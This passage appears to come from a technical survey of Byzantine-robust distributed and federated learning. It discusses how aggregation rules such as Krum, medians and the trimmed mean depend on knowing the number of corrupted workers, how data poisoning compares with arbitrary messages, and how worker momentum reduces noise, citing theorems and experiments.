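As of 2026, the floor for heterogeneous data still stands for any method that trains a single model for everyone. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, avoid it by changing the goal. Their workers share a representation, the part of a model that turns raw inputs into useful features, and each worker keeps a final linear layer, its head, to itself. In every round, a worker does the following:

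1. It fits its head to one batch of its own data, using the current representation.
2. It computes the gradient of the representation on a second batch.
3. It sends a running average of these gradients to the server, which combines them with a robust rule.

The heads account for the differences between workers. If one representation suits every worker, the honest workers' gradients for it converge as training proceeds and as each batch grows. Toso and colleagues prove an error bound in which one part shrinks with more rounds and the rest shrinks with more samples per worker, so there is no irreducible term like κG².

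The main assumption is that such a representation exists and that, with the right head, it fits every honest worker's data up to random noise. The honest heads must also differ enough to determine the representation, each worker must fit its head exactly in every round, and κ must be small. One remaining error term is proportional to κ times the size of a head divided by the number of samples per worker. Adding workers does not reduce this term unless κ also falls, because each worker must learn its head from its own data alone.

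## The assumption that the number of corrupted workers is known

Every guarantee for these rules covers at most f Byzantine workers. Most of the rules also use f in their calculations, so someone has to choose its value before training starts.

Byzantine fault tolerance and robust statistics both fix such a number in advance. The generals' algorithm needs more rounds of messages the more traitors it has to withstand, and a replicated system needs 2f + 1 copies to survive f faults. In Schneider's account, f describes the system's design. Whether more than f faults will occur depends on the machines. Similarly, a statistician who trims data has to choose what share to cut, and whether that share is large enough depends on the data.

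Blanchard and colleagues simply take f as given. It enters the rules in different places:

| Rule | Where f enters |
|---|---|
| Krum | Each score counts n − f − 2 neighbours |
| Multi-Krum | Also in m, the number of vectors averaged, if m = n − f |
| Geometric median of group means | The number of groups, k, must be larger than 2f |
| Trimmed mean | The trimming share, β, must be at least f/n |
| Coordinate-wise median | Nowhere, but an honest majority is necessary |

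The geometric median without groups does not use f either. Yin and colleagues note that setting β too large weakens the trimmed mean's guarantee.

### Can past failures supply the number?

Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows f, because it "can be estimated from the existing system failures statistics". This is reasonable for hardware faults. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of returning wrong numbers in any round, independently of the others. On average, one machine is faulty per round, and more than eight are faulty only about once in a million rounds, so f = 8 is a fairly safe choice.

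Real failure logs may not support such a calculation. They mostly record stoppages, such as the job failures that Li and colleagues counted, and may omit a machine that keeps running but returns wrong numbers. Machines also do not always fail independently. A bad software update can make all 1,000 return wrong numbers in the same round, even if nothing similar has happened before.

The argument is much weaker when an attacker corrupts the workers. The number corrupted in past attacks doesn't limit the number in the next one, and an attacker who learns that the server trims four values from each end has a reason to take over a fifth worker. Failure statistics help least in the case Chen and colleagues had in mind, where outsiders could reprogram the phones.

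In an open system, one party can also register many workers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If 1,000 people contribute one phone each and an attacker registers 1,000 fake ones, half of the workers are Byzantine and no rule can guarantee anything, although only one participant in 1,001 is dishonest. This problem does not arise in the Byzantine generals problem, where the set of generals is known. In an open system, any limit on f is only as reliable as whatever stops people from adding workers, such as identity checks or a fee.

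The server cannot count the Byzantine workers by looking at the vectors it receives, because an outlier may come from an honest worker with unusual data.

### The cost of a wrong number

Let f be the actual number of Byzantine workers and f̂ the number that the server's rule is set to tolerate. If f̂ is less than f, the damage can be unlimited. With 20 workers and f̂ = 4, the trimmed mean removes the four largest and four smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other 12. If five Byzantine workers all send some huge value x, one copy survives the trimming and shifts the average by about x/12.

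Krum can tolerate an f̂ that is one too low, because the original rule then counts n − f − 1 neighbours, which makes it identical to the modified Krum that has a proof for n > 2f. If f̂ is three too low, Krum loses this protection. Suppose that 16 honest workers send 0, four workers are Byzantine, and f̂ = 1, so that each score counts 17 neighbours. One Byzantine worker sends a and the other three send 10a. An honest vector then scores a² + 100a² = 101a², while the vector at a scores 16a² + 81a² = 97a², so Krum outputs a, however large a is.

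Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, used the (f, κ) definition of robustness to study both underestimates and overestimates of the number of Byzantine workers. They proved that a rule robust to f̂ Byzantine workers may have no finite κ when there are more than f̂. Training can then diverge from any starting point with any constant step size, even on a loss that ordinary gradient descent minimises easily.

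A rule with f̂ too high stays robust, but it becomes less accurate than it could be. Suppose that 16 of 20 workers send 0 and the other four send 1. A rule set for f̂ = 4 has to output exactly 0, because the 16 workers that agree may be the only honest ones. If all 20 are in fact honest, the correct mean is 0.2 and the mean squared spread is 0.16. The squared error is 0.04, so κ is at least 0.25 even though nobody is attacking. In general, this argument gives

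κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.33 for f̂ = 4, 0.6 for f̂ = 6 and 1 for f̂ = 8. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that a version of Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. Because this factor is so large, the result indicates how the error grows with f̂ but not how large the error actually is.

The coordinate-wise median also has this cost, although it does not use f. It tolerates any minority of Byzantine workers, so the limit applies to it with f̂ equal to the largest possible minority. With 20 workers and no attackers, f̂ is nine and κ is at least 9/11, or 0.82. In the same situation, the trimmed mean set for one Byzantine worker has a κ of only 1/19, or 0.05.

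Chen, Zhang and Huang illustrate this with an experiment. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. Either all workers were honest, or four sent random vectors. The table shows accuracy in per cent for nearly even and very uneven data. Random guessing would give 10%.

| f̂ | No attackers, even | No attackers, uneven | Four attackers, even | Four attackers, uneven |
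|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 47.3 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With four attackers, setting f̂ to 3 instead of 4 lowered the score by 50 percentage points on even data and 43 on uneven data. Setting it to 7 lowered the score by less than two points on even data but by 11 on uneven data. The last row also gives the score for the coordinate-wise median, because trimming seven of 16 values from each end leaves the two middle ones. On uneven data without attackers, the median scored 22 points below the plain mean.

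With f̂ = 4 and uneven data, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because the attackers' random vectors had the most extreme values and the server trimmed them instead of honest ones. Attackers whose vectors were closer to the honest ones would not help in this way.

When honest workers have similar data, it is safer on these figures to set f̂ too high than too low, since a value slightly too low can ruin the model and one much too high does little harm. With heterogeneous data, a high f̂ does considerable harm, so a good estimate of f is much more useful.

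### When the server draws new workers every round

In federated learning, the server usually contacts only some of the phones in each round. Even if it knows exactly what share of the whole pool is Byzantine, the number among those it draws is random. Suppose that 10% of a large pool is Byzantine and the server draws 20 workers per round. It will draw two Byzantine workers on average, but often more:

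| f̂ | Rounds with more than f̂ Byzantine workers | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | Almost certain |
| 4 | 4.3% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 0.24% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 6% |
| 9 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |

A server that sets f̂ = 4, twice the average number of Byzantine workers per round, will still draw more than four about once every 23 rounds. With the trimmed mean, the Byzantine workers can move the parameters anywhere in a single such round.

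Larger samples help because the share of Byzantine workers in them varies less. By a Chernoff bound, sampling 260 workers per round is enough to keep the chance of any bad round in 1,000 at or below 1% for a rule that tolerates 20% Byzantine workers. The median tolerates any Byzantine minority, so 23 workers are enough. The required number grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

In 2024, Allouah and colleagues proved a nearly optimal convergence rate for training with sampled workers. Chen, Zhang and Huang point out that this theorem requires the server to assume a larger share of Byzantine workers in the sample than there is in the pool. The larger share is needed because, as the table shows, nearly a third of the rounds exceed the limit when the server assumes the exact share (f̂ = 2).

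Random draws also limit the damage only if the attacker cannot choose after the draw which workers to corrupt. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a server that computes an approximate coordinate-wise median for up to a million participants. It divides them into small random committees that do the arithmetic on encrypted shares of the data. The median can be computed without knowing f, but the cryptography is secure only if less than a third of each committee is Byzantine. Touat and colleagues therefore require less than a quarter of all participants to be Byzantine, which leaves a margin for unlucky draws. If 20% of the participants are Byzantine, the chance that they make up a third or more of a random committee of 300 is below one in two million.

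The system draws its committees once and then reuses them, and the proof assumes that the attacker chose which participants to corrupt before the draw. An attacker that could choose afterwards would need to corrupt only 100 participants out of a million to control a third of a committee of 300.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows the attacker to switch workers between rounds, but not to corrupt the stored data. If the attacker can also corrupt data, the guarantee holds only while at most f different workers have had their data corrupted over the whole of training. An attacker that corrupts the data of two new workers in each round would reach a limit of ten after five rounds, even if it never controls more than two workers at once.

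### What can replace the number

Every method needs some limit on corruption, but some replace a limit on f with something else, such as clean data at the server. In FLTrust (2021), the server computes its own update from a small dataset that it trusts. It weights each worker's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and the server's, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all updates to the length of the server's own and takes their weighted average.

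In the seven-gradient example, suppose the server's own gradient is (1, 1). The honest vectors get weights close to 1, and the two at (−4, −4) get zero. No vector with a positive weight points away from the server's gradient, so their average can't either, even if six of the seven workers are Byzantine. Zeno, a method from 2019, uses data at the server to test whether each update would lower the loss.

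These methods work only if the server's data resemble the honest workers' data. A phone whose owner writes in a rare language may get a weight near zero if the trusted set lacks that language. Chen, Zhang and Huang add that collecting representative data at the server raises the privacy concern that federated learning was meant to avoid.

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) proposes a method for any number of Byzantine workers, but notes that when they are the majority, accurate learning is impossible without additional information. Yin and colleagues mention two approaches to this case from robust statistics. List-decodable learning returns several candidate answers, at least one of which is good, and semi-verified learning uses a few trusted data points to choose among the possibilities.

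A limit on what each corrupted worker can do can also take the place of a limit on f, the number of corrupted workers. Peng and colleagues' label-poisoning setting limits workers in this way, so the server can use the plain mean. Computing the mean does not require f, so a wrong guess about f cannot make the result worse.

### Corrupted records and corrupted workers

Robust statistics measures corruption by the number of corrupted observations, whereas the rules for distributed training measure it by the number of corrupted workers, f. Suppose that 100 workers hold 1,000 records each and 1% of all the records are poisoned. If the 1,000 poisoned records are all on one worker, f is 1 and every rule tolerates this. If there are ten on each worker, f is 100 and none of the guarantees apply. Even one poisoned record on each of 50 workers is enough to void the guarantees, because half of the workers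 then count as corrupted, although only 0.05% of the records are bad.

The guarantees may fail without much harm to the model. If each record's gradient has length at most C, replacing ten of 1,000 records shifts a worker's average gradient by at most 0.02C. But the server cannot remove this shift by discarding outliers. If the poisoned records shift every worker's gradient by the same amount in the same direction, the median, the trimmed mean and the gradient Krum selects all shift with them. Each worker would have to limit the shift itself, for example by applying a robust rule to the gradients of its own records.

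Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analysed both kinds of corruption together. In their model, f workers have entirely poisoned data, and p of the s records on every worker may be poisoned too. For strongly convex losses, and a somewhat wider class, the best achievable excess loss is of order

(f/n)·G²/L + (p/s)·dσ²/L.

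Here G² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another, dσ² is the variance of the gradient of a single record, and L is the strong-convexity constant. The first term accounts for the effect of corrupted workers and the second for that of corrupted records.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, when the data are heterogeneous, a given share of bad records does more harm concentrated in wholly poisoned workers than spread evenly across all workers. According to the formula, this holds when G² is larger than dσ². With shuffled data, G² is only about dσ²/s, so spreading the bad records does more harm. In the example with 1,000 records per worker, spreading the poisoned 1% evenly would do about 1,000 times as much harm as putting it all on one worker, ignoring constants.

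They also asked whether defending against arbitrary messages is excessive if real attackers can only poison data. They found that it is not, because the smallest error that anyone can guarantee against f wholly poisoned workers is of the same order as the error that a trimmed mean with momentum achieves against f Byzantine workers. Peng and colleagues object that this comparison lets poisoned data do unlimited damage. Their own result in favour of the plain mean assumes that the damage is limited, so the two findings are compatible.

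The equivalence concerns the loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found a difference in generalisation, which is how well the model performs on new data. They measured stability, which is how much the loss on any example can change when one honest record is replaced. A model that changes a lot may have fit its training data too closely.

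For convex losses with bounded gradients, they studied a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the least variance in any direction. Poisoned data on f workers add a term to the instability that is of order f/(n − f), exact up to constants. Arbitrary messages from f workers can add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is n/3 or more. With 15 workers, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 for f = 5, and 0.88 and 2.65 for f = 7. The gap arises because a poisoned worker computes real gradients from data fixed in advance, while a Byzantine worker can adapt its messages to what the others send.

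Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound for arbitrary messages when f is below n/3. In their simulations with 15 workers, arbitrary messages did more harm than the worst poisoned data for every f from 1 to 7, but it is still unknown whether the gap is more than a constant factor when f is below n/3. Their theorems measure both kinds of corruption by the number of workers affected, and they leave workers with partly poisoned data to future work.

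Boudou and colleagues see a practical use for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a worker show, without revealing its data, that its update matches a dataset it committed to earlier. With such proofs, a Byzantine worker could do no more harm than a worker with poisoned data. The server would still need a robust rule, because the proofs cannot show that the data are true.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned data with arbitrary gradients on neural networks, where the theorems for convex losses do not apply. They gave both kinds of attacker the same knowledge and let both adapt in every round. Poisoned data were less effective overall, but either attack could produce the most severe outcome. In some settings, poisoning as little as 1% of the data points reduced the network to guessing.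 This attacker knew the current parameters and could submit new data in every round, so the result does not show that someone who poisons a dataset once, before training, could do the same.

Bouaziz and colleagues define the corrupted share for any source of gradients, which may be a data point, a machine or a user account, so a 10% limit is a different assumption in each case. An attacker with one account may control several machines, and a machine that follows the protocol may hold records from many people, some of whom are lying.

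## The assumption that honest gradients vary little

Even with i.i.d. data and a correct limit on f, the rules guarantee only that the server's output lies close to the true gradient g, and how close depends on how much the honest gradients vary. But a short gradient descent step lowers the loss only if the output points less than 90° away from g.

### Close to the gradient but pointing uphill

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) illustrates the difference with a single parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1. It lies within the honest range, as guaranteed, and its squared error is only 1.5 times the honest spread, while the proven κ for n = 5 and f = 2 allows 36 times. But the median has the wrong sign, so the server raises the parameter when it should lower it.

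An output is certain to point downhill only if its distance from g is smaller than ‖g‖, the length of g. If g is 0.1 in this example, the median's error is 0.2, which is larger than ‖g‖, but the same error would be harmless if g were 5.

The seven-gradient example shows how a rule can work early in training and fail later. Suppose g has shrunk from (1, 1) to (0.05, 0.05), while the honest gradients scatter around it as before and the two attackers still send (−4, −4).

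| Rule | Output at g = (1, 1) | Output at g = (0.05, 0.05) | A short step now leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | (1.0, 0.9) | (0.05, −0.05) | Neither up nor down |
| Geometric median | (0.94, 0.91) | (−0.01, −0.04) | Uphill |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.9, 0.9) | (−0.05, −0.05) | Straight uphill |
| Trimmed mean, β = 2/7 | (0.9, 0.9) | (−0.05, −0.05) | Straight uphill |

Each rule's output is as far from g as it was before, but that distance now matters more because g is so short. Krum does worse if the attackers copy the honest vector (−0.15, −0.15), because it then outputs that vector.

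Xie and colleagues tested this weakness on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The attackers sent the reversed mean of the honest gradients. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum failed with 11 Byzantine workers when the reversed vectors were as long as the honest mean or shorter, but it withstood vectors ten times as long. This explains why Krum did well in its original experiments, where the omniscient attackers scaled up their reversed gradients.

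Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not contradict the earlier theorems. Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience requires the average output to point downhill, but their proof that Krum meets this requirement covers only cases where the gradient is more than η times as long as the noise. With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, η is about 59.

### The nearly flat region around a minimum

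Near a minimum, as noted earlier, g shrinks while the noise usually does not, so training eventually violates Krum's condition, η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖. Larger batches only postpone this. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, η is about 14.4. If one sample's gradient typically deviates from g by ten times the length of g, each worker needs a batch of about 20,800 samples. Once g is ten times shorter, the batch must be 100 times larger, or about two million samples. (The total deviation also grows with the number of parameters.)

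The shorter proof for Krum given earlier reduces these figures to about 1,270 and 127,000 samples, but the batch still has to grow without limit. At the minimum, g is zero, so no batch is large enough unless the noise is also zero, which requires a model that fits every training example exactly. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* calls this assumption "vanishing variance".

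Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a basin where the loss is "almost flat". The theorem does not cover training inside this basin, where ‖g‖ is smaller than η·√d·σ and Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

The width of the basin depends on the loss. For a single parameter θ with loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ. If each honest gradient has a typical error of 0.1 and η = 14.4, the guarantee ends once θ is within 1.44 of the minimum, although one honest worker's gradient would usually point the right way until θ is within about 0.1. If the attackers push θ back out of the basin, the guarantee applies again and steps lead inwards on average. With the same error, a flatter loss such as θ²/200 has a basin 100 times as wide.

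### Noise without an attacker

Large variation can make these rules inaccurate even when every worker is honest and all data come from one distribution. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in which each honest gradient is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0. With any odd number of workers, Krum and the median output −1 or +1, whereas the plain average approaches 0 as the number of workers grows.

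They found a similar effect on MNIST with 16 workers and batches of a single image. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the images evenly among the workers, so the data were i.i.d. Most of the gradients in any round came from the two most common digits, and the gradients of rarer digits looked like outliers. The median and the geometric median never exceeded 75% accuracy, which is the share of those two digits in the data. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, because trimming leaves in some gradients from rare digits.

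### Small errors that add up

Statisticians usually want one good estimate, but training uses thousands in succession, each starting from the parameters that the previous ones produced. The direction of the errors therefore matters as much as their size. Suppose the server's output has a random error of about 0.3 in each round and a constant bias of 0.03. In any single round, the bias is a tenth of the random error and can't be detected. Over 10,000 rounds, the random errors largely cancel, leaving a total of about 30, while the biases add up to 300.

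This drift stops where the true gradient cancels the bias. If the loss is (L/2)θ² and the bias is b, θ settles at a distance b/L from the minimum, where the loss is b²/(2L) above its lowest value. Smaller steps reduce the effect of random errors, because more of them cancel before θ has moved far, but they make θ take longer to settle and do not change where it settles.

Attackers can create such a bias without sending conspicuous values. If six of 20 workers always send values at the lower edge of the honest range, and honest gradients are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the median is on average about 0.56σ too low. Training then ends at the wrong parameters even though the server's single-round guarantee holds in every round.

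### Rules that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule of the usual kind can avoid this. They consider any method whose result stays the same if the workers' gradients are shuffled within each round. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all belong to this class, since they treat every round as new. So does a server that stores all past gradients but not the names of their senders. For every such method, if n is large enough, some strongly convex problem leaves an excess loss of order

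(f/n)·dσ²/L,

no matter how long training continues. As L shrinks and the loss becomes flatter, this error grows without limit.

The proof compares two situations with one parameter, θ, shown here with example numbers. In the honest situation, each of the 100 workers sends θ with a probability of 98% and θ − 7.07 with a probability of 2%. These gradients have a standard deviation of about 1 and an average of θ − 0.14, so the minimum is at 0.14. In the attacked situation, 88 honest workers always send θ, so the minimum is at 0. The 12 Byzantine workers randomly draw how many of 100 workers would have sent θ − 7.07 in the honest situation, which is two on average. That many of the 12 send θ − 7.07, and the rest send θ.

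The server receives the same mixture of values in both situations. If it ignores who sent each value, it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. The attack would fail only if a round required more than 12 rare values, and the chance of this happening even once in 1,000 rounds is below one in 5,000.

Knowing which worker sent each value would be enough to tell the two situations apart. After 1,000 rounds of the honest situation, each worker has sent the rare value about 20 times. In the attacked situation, each of the 12 Byzantine workers has sent it about 167 times, and the other 88 have never sent it.

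The theorem applies to workers that draw fresh samples, not to those that use all of a fixed dataset in every round. It also concerns the worst case, and Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, do not take it to mean that methods without memory fail on every problem. Rare, large gradients make the attack especially effective. But repeating Yin and colleagues' argument for a single estimate in every round shows that a smaller bias, of order f/n times the noise, remains even when the noise is normally distributed.

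### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its own gradients, known as worker momentum. If Vᵢ is the new gradient of worker i and mᵢ its running average, the worker computes

mᵢ ← w·Vᵢ + (1 − w)·mᵢ

and sends mᵢ. The server applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to these averages and takes a step with the result. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0.01, which programmers usually call a momentum of 0.99, the newest gradient counts for 1% of the average and a gradient from 100 rounds ago for 0.37%.

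Honest errors are independent from round to round, so averaging cancels them, but it does not cancel a constant bias. If the parameters stayed still, the variance of an honest worker's average would be w/(2 − w) times that of a single gradient. With w = 0.01, the variance would fall by a factor of 199, as it would with a batch 199 times larger, but with almost no extra computation. In the two situations above, an attacker that averaged its own messages would send about θ − 1.18. Honest workers would send exactly θ in the attacked situation and values within roughly 0.07 of θ − 0.14 in the honest one.

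Byzantine workers can still send any vector instead of a true average, but to go unnoticed they now have to stay within a much narrower range. In the example with six Byzantine workers out of 20, the bias of the median shrinks from 0.56σ to about 0.04σ.

The workers need to do the averaging, before the server combines their gradients. In ordinary training, the server often keeps a running average of the combined gradient. This would not help here, because the attackers' bias has already entered the combined gradient, and averaging over time preserves it.

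Momentum also introduces a bias of its own, because old gradients belong to old parameters. The average age of the gradients in mᵢ is (1 − w)/w rounds. The table shows the effect for a loss of θ²/2 if θ moves steadily by 0.001 per round:

| Weight w | Average age in rounds | Remaining noise | Error from old gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no momentum) | 0 | σ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.23σ | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.07σ | 0.099 |
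| 0.001 | 999 | 0.02σ | 0.999 |

A smaller w brings honest workers' messages closer together but moves their average further from g. Taking smaller steps reduces this error, because old gradients are nearly correct if the parameters have hardly moved. Karimireddy and colleagues set w to 8Mη, where M is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes and η is the step size. Over a run of T rounds, both w and η are of order 1/√T. Honest messages therefore vary less in longer runs, so the algorithm produces the small variation that Krum's theorem assumes.

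The average of ‖g‖² over the run is then of order

√( (dσ²/T)·(1/n + f/n) ),

leaving out constants, and it tends to zero as T grows. The term f/n does not shrink when workers are added in proportion. With four Byzantine workers, reaching a given accuracy takes about five times as many rounds as with none.

This theorem works with any rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the honest variance. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centred clipping, which has a proof only for f/n up to 0.1 and requires a rough estimate of the noise level. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* removed both restrictions, proving convergence for six other rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and a modified Krum, whenever f < n/2. The proof assumes only that the loss is smooth and that honest gradients are correct on average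 and have bounded variance.

### Measured effects of momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and small batches of 32 images. Five workers were Byzantine in three of the four attacks, and 11 were in the other. Without momentum, all the robust rules lost considerable accuracy to attacks that hid small, consistent errors within the noise of the honest gradients. Momentum generally improved all of the rules, and a larger momentum made training more stable.

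The 2022 paper reports a much larger set of tests, covering 1,512 settings with five runs each. With five Byzantine workers and w = 0.01, the six rules it covers reached about the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as training without an attack. The same rules without momentum did badly against some attacks. Momentum without a suitable rule also failed on CIFAR-10, where a method that discards the longest vectors did equally badly with and without momentum. Setting w = 0.01 protected centred clipping from one attack but made it perform much worse against mislabelled data.

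Momentum requires the same workers to remain Byzantine throughout training, an assumption that the original rules did not need. A worker's past is informative only if the worker stays honest or stays Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if attackers can take over different workers in every round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. Registering participants in advance stops one machine from posing as another, but it does not stop an attacker from moving between registered machines. The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows such an attacker, but it requires a fixed dataset and a strongly convex loss.

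### What momentum removes and what it leaves

In April 2026, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much of the final error comes from noise and how much from heterogeneous data. They use the (f, κ) definition of robustness and the constants G and B that describe how much honest workers disagree. After many rounds, the average of ‖g‖², where g now stands for the mean gradient of the honest workers' losses, is at most of order

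- (κ·dσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum,
- κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum.

Momentum removes the noise term entirely. It does not make training converge faster, since the part of the error that depends on the number of rounds T shrinks like 1/√T with or without it. It also does not help with heterogeneous data, because averaging over time only gives more precise estimates of gradients that truly differ.

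Ruan and colleagues also proved that neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. For the noise term, they constructed a problem and an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ permits in every round, always in a direction that adds to the drift. They designed this rule only for the proof, so although κ alone cannot support a better guarantee, a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better than its κ suggests.

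Their experiments separated the two sources of error. Seventeen honest workers trained a small neural network on MNIST with four rules. With batches of 64 and very uneven data, momentum made almost no difference, and all the rules did worse than plain averaging. With batches of one image and nearly even data, the rules did much worse than averaging without momentum and about as well with it. Another test combined uneven data with small batches and made four of the 17 workers Byzantine. Momentum helped under each of three attacks but never closed the whole gap. The pattern was the same for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

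### Reducing the variation further

Correcting old gradients for the movement of the parameters can improve on momentum. Each worker computes two gradients on its new batch, one at the current parameters and one at the previous ones, and adds their difference to the running average before updating it. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that with this correction the average of ‖g‖² falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a gradient of length 0.01 takes a million rounds instead of 100 million. But each round needs twice as many gradient computations, and the gradient of every sample has to change smoothly.

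In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) have each worker keep a running average of its gradients and a running average of that average, both with weight w. For small w, the second average halves the variance but doubles the average age of the gradients. Ordinary momentum with half the weight has the same variance and nearly the same average age, so the halving is less of an advantage than it seems.

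The benefit that Li and colleagues prove is in communication. Their workers save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of the change since the last message. In their bound, one error from this compression is of order w⁴, compared with w² for an earlier method with single momentum, so it matters less when w is small. They tested the method on a classification task with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The honest workers' messages varied about as little as those of a method that occasionally computes full gradients, and they varied even less in a version with the two-gradient correction. The error from heterogeneous data, of order κG², remains in both versions.

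Two other methods from 2026 limit the damage by fixing the size of the server's step. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) divides the combined momentum by its length, so that attackers can influence only its direction. Malinovsky and colleagues use Muon, an optimiser used for language models, which rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in all directions. When they trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories under attack, it predicted text better with Muon than with the versions of stochastic gradient descent they tested. Both methods need worker momentum to keep the direction reliable, and both still have an error floor when honest workers hold different data.
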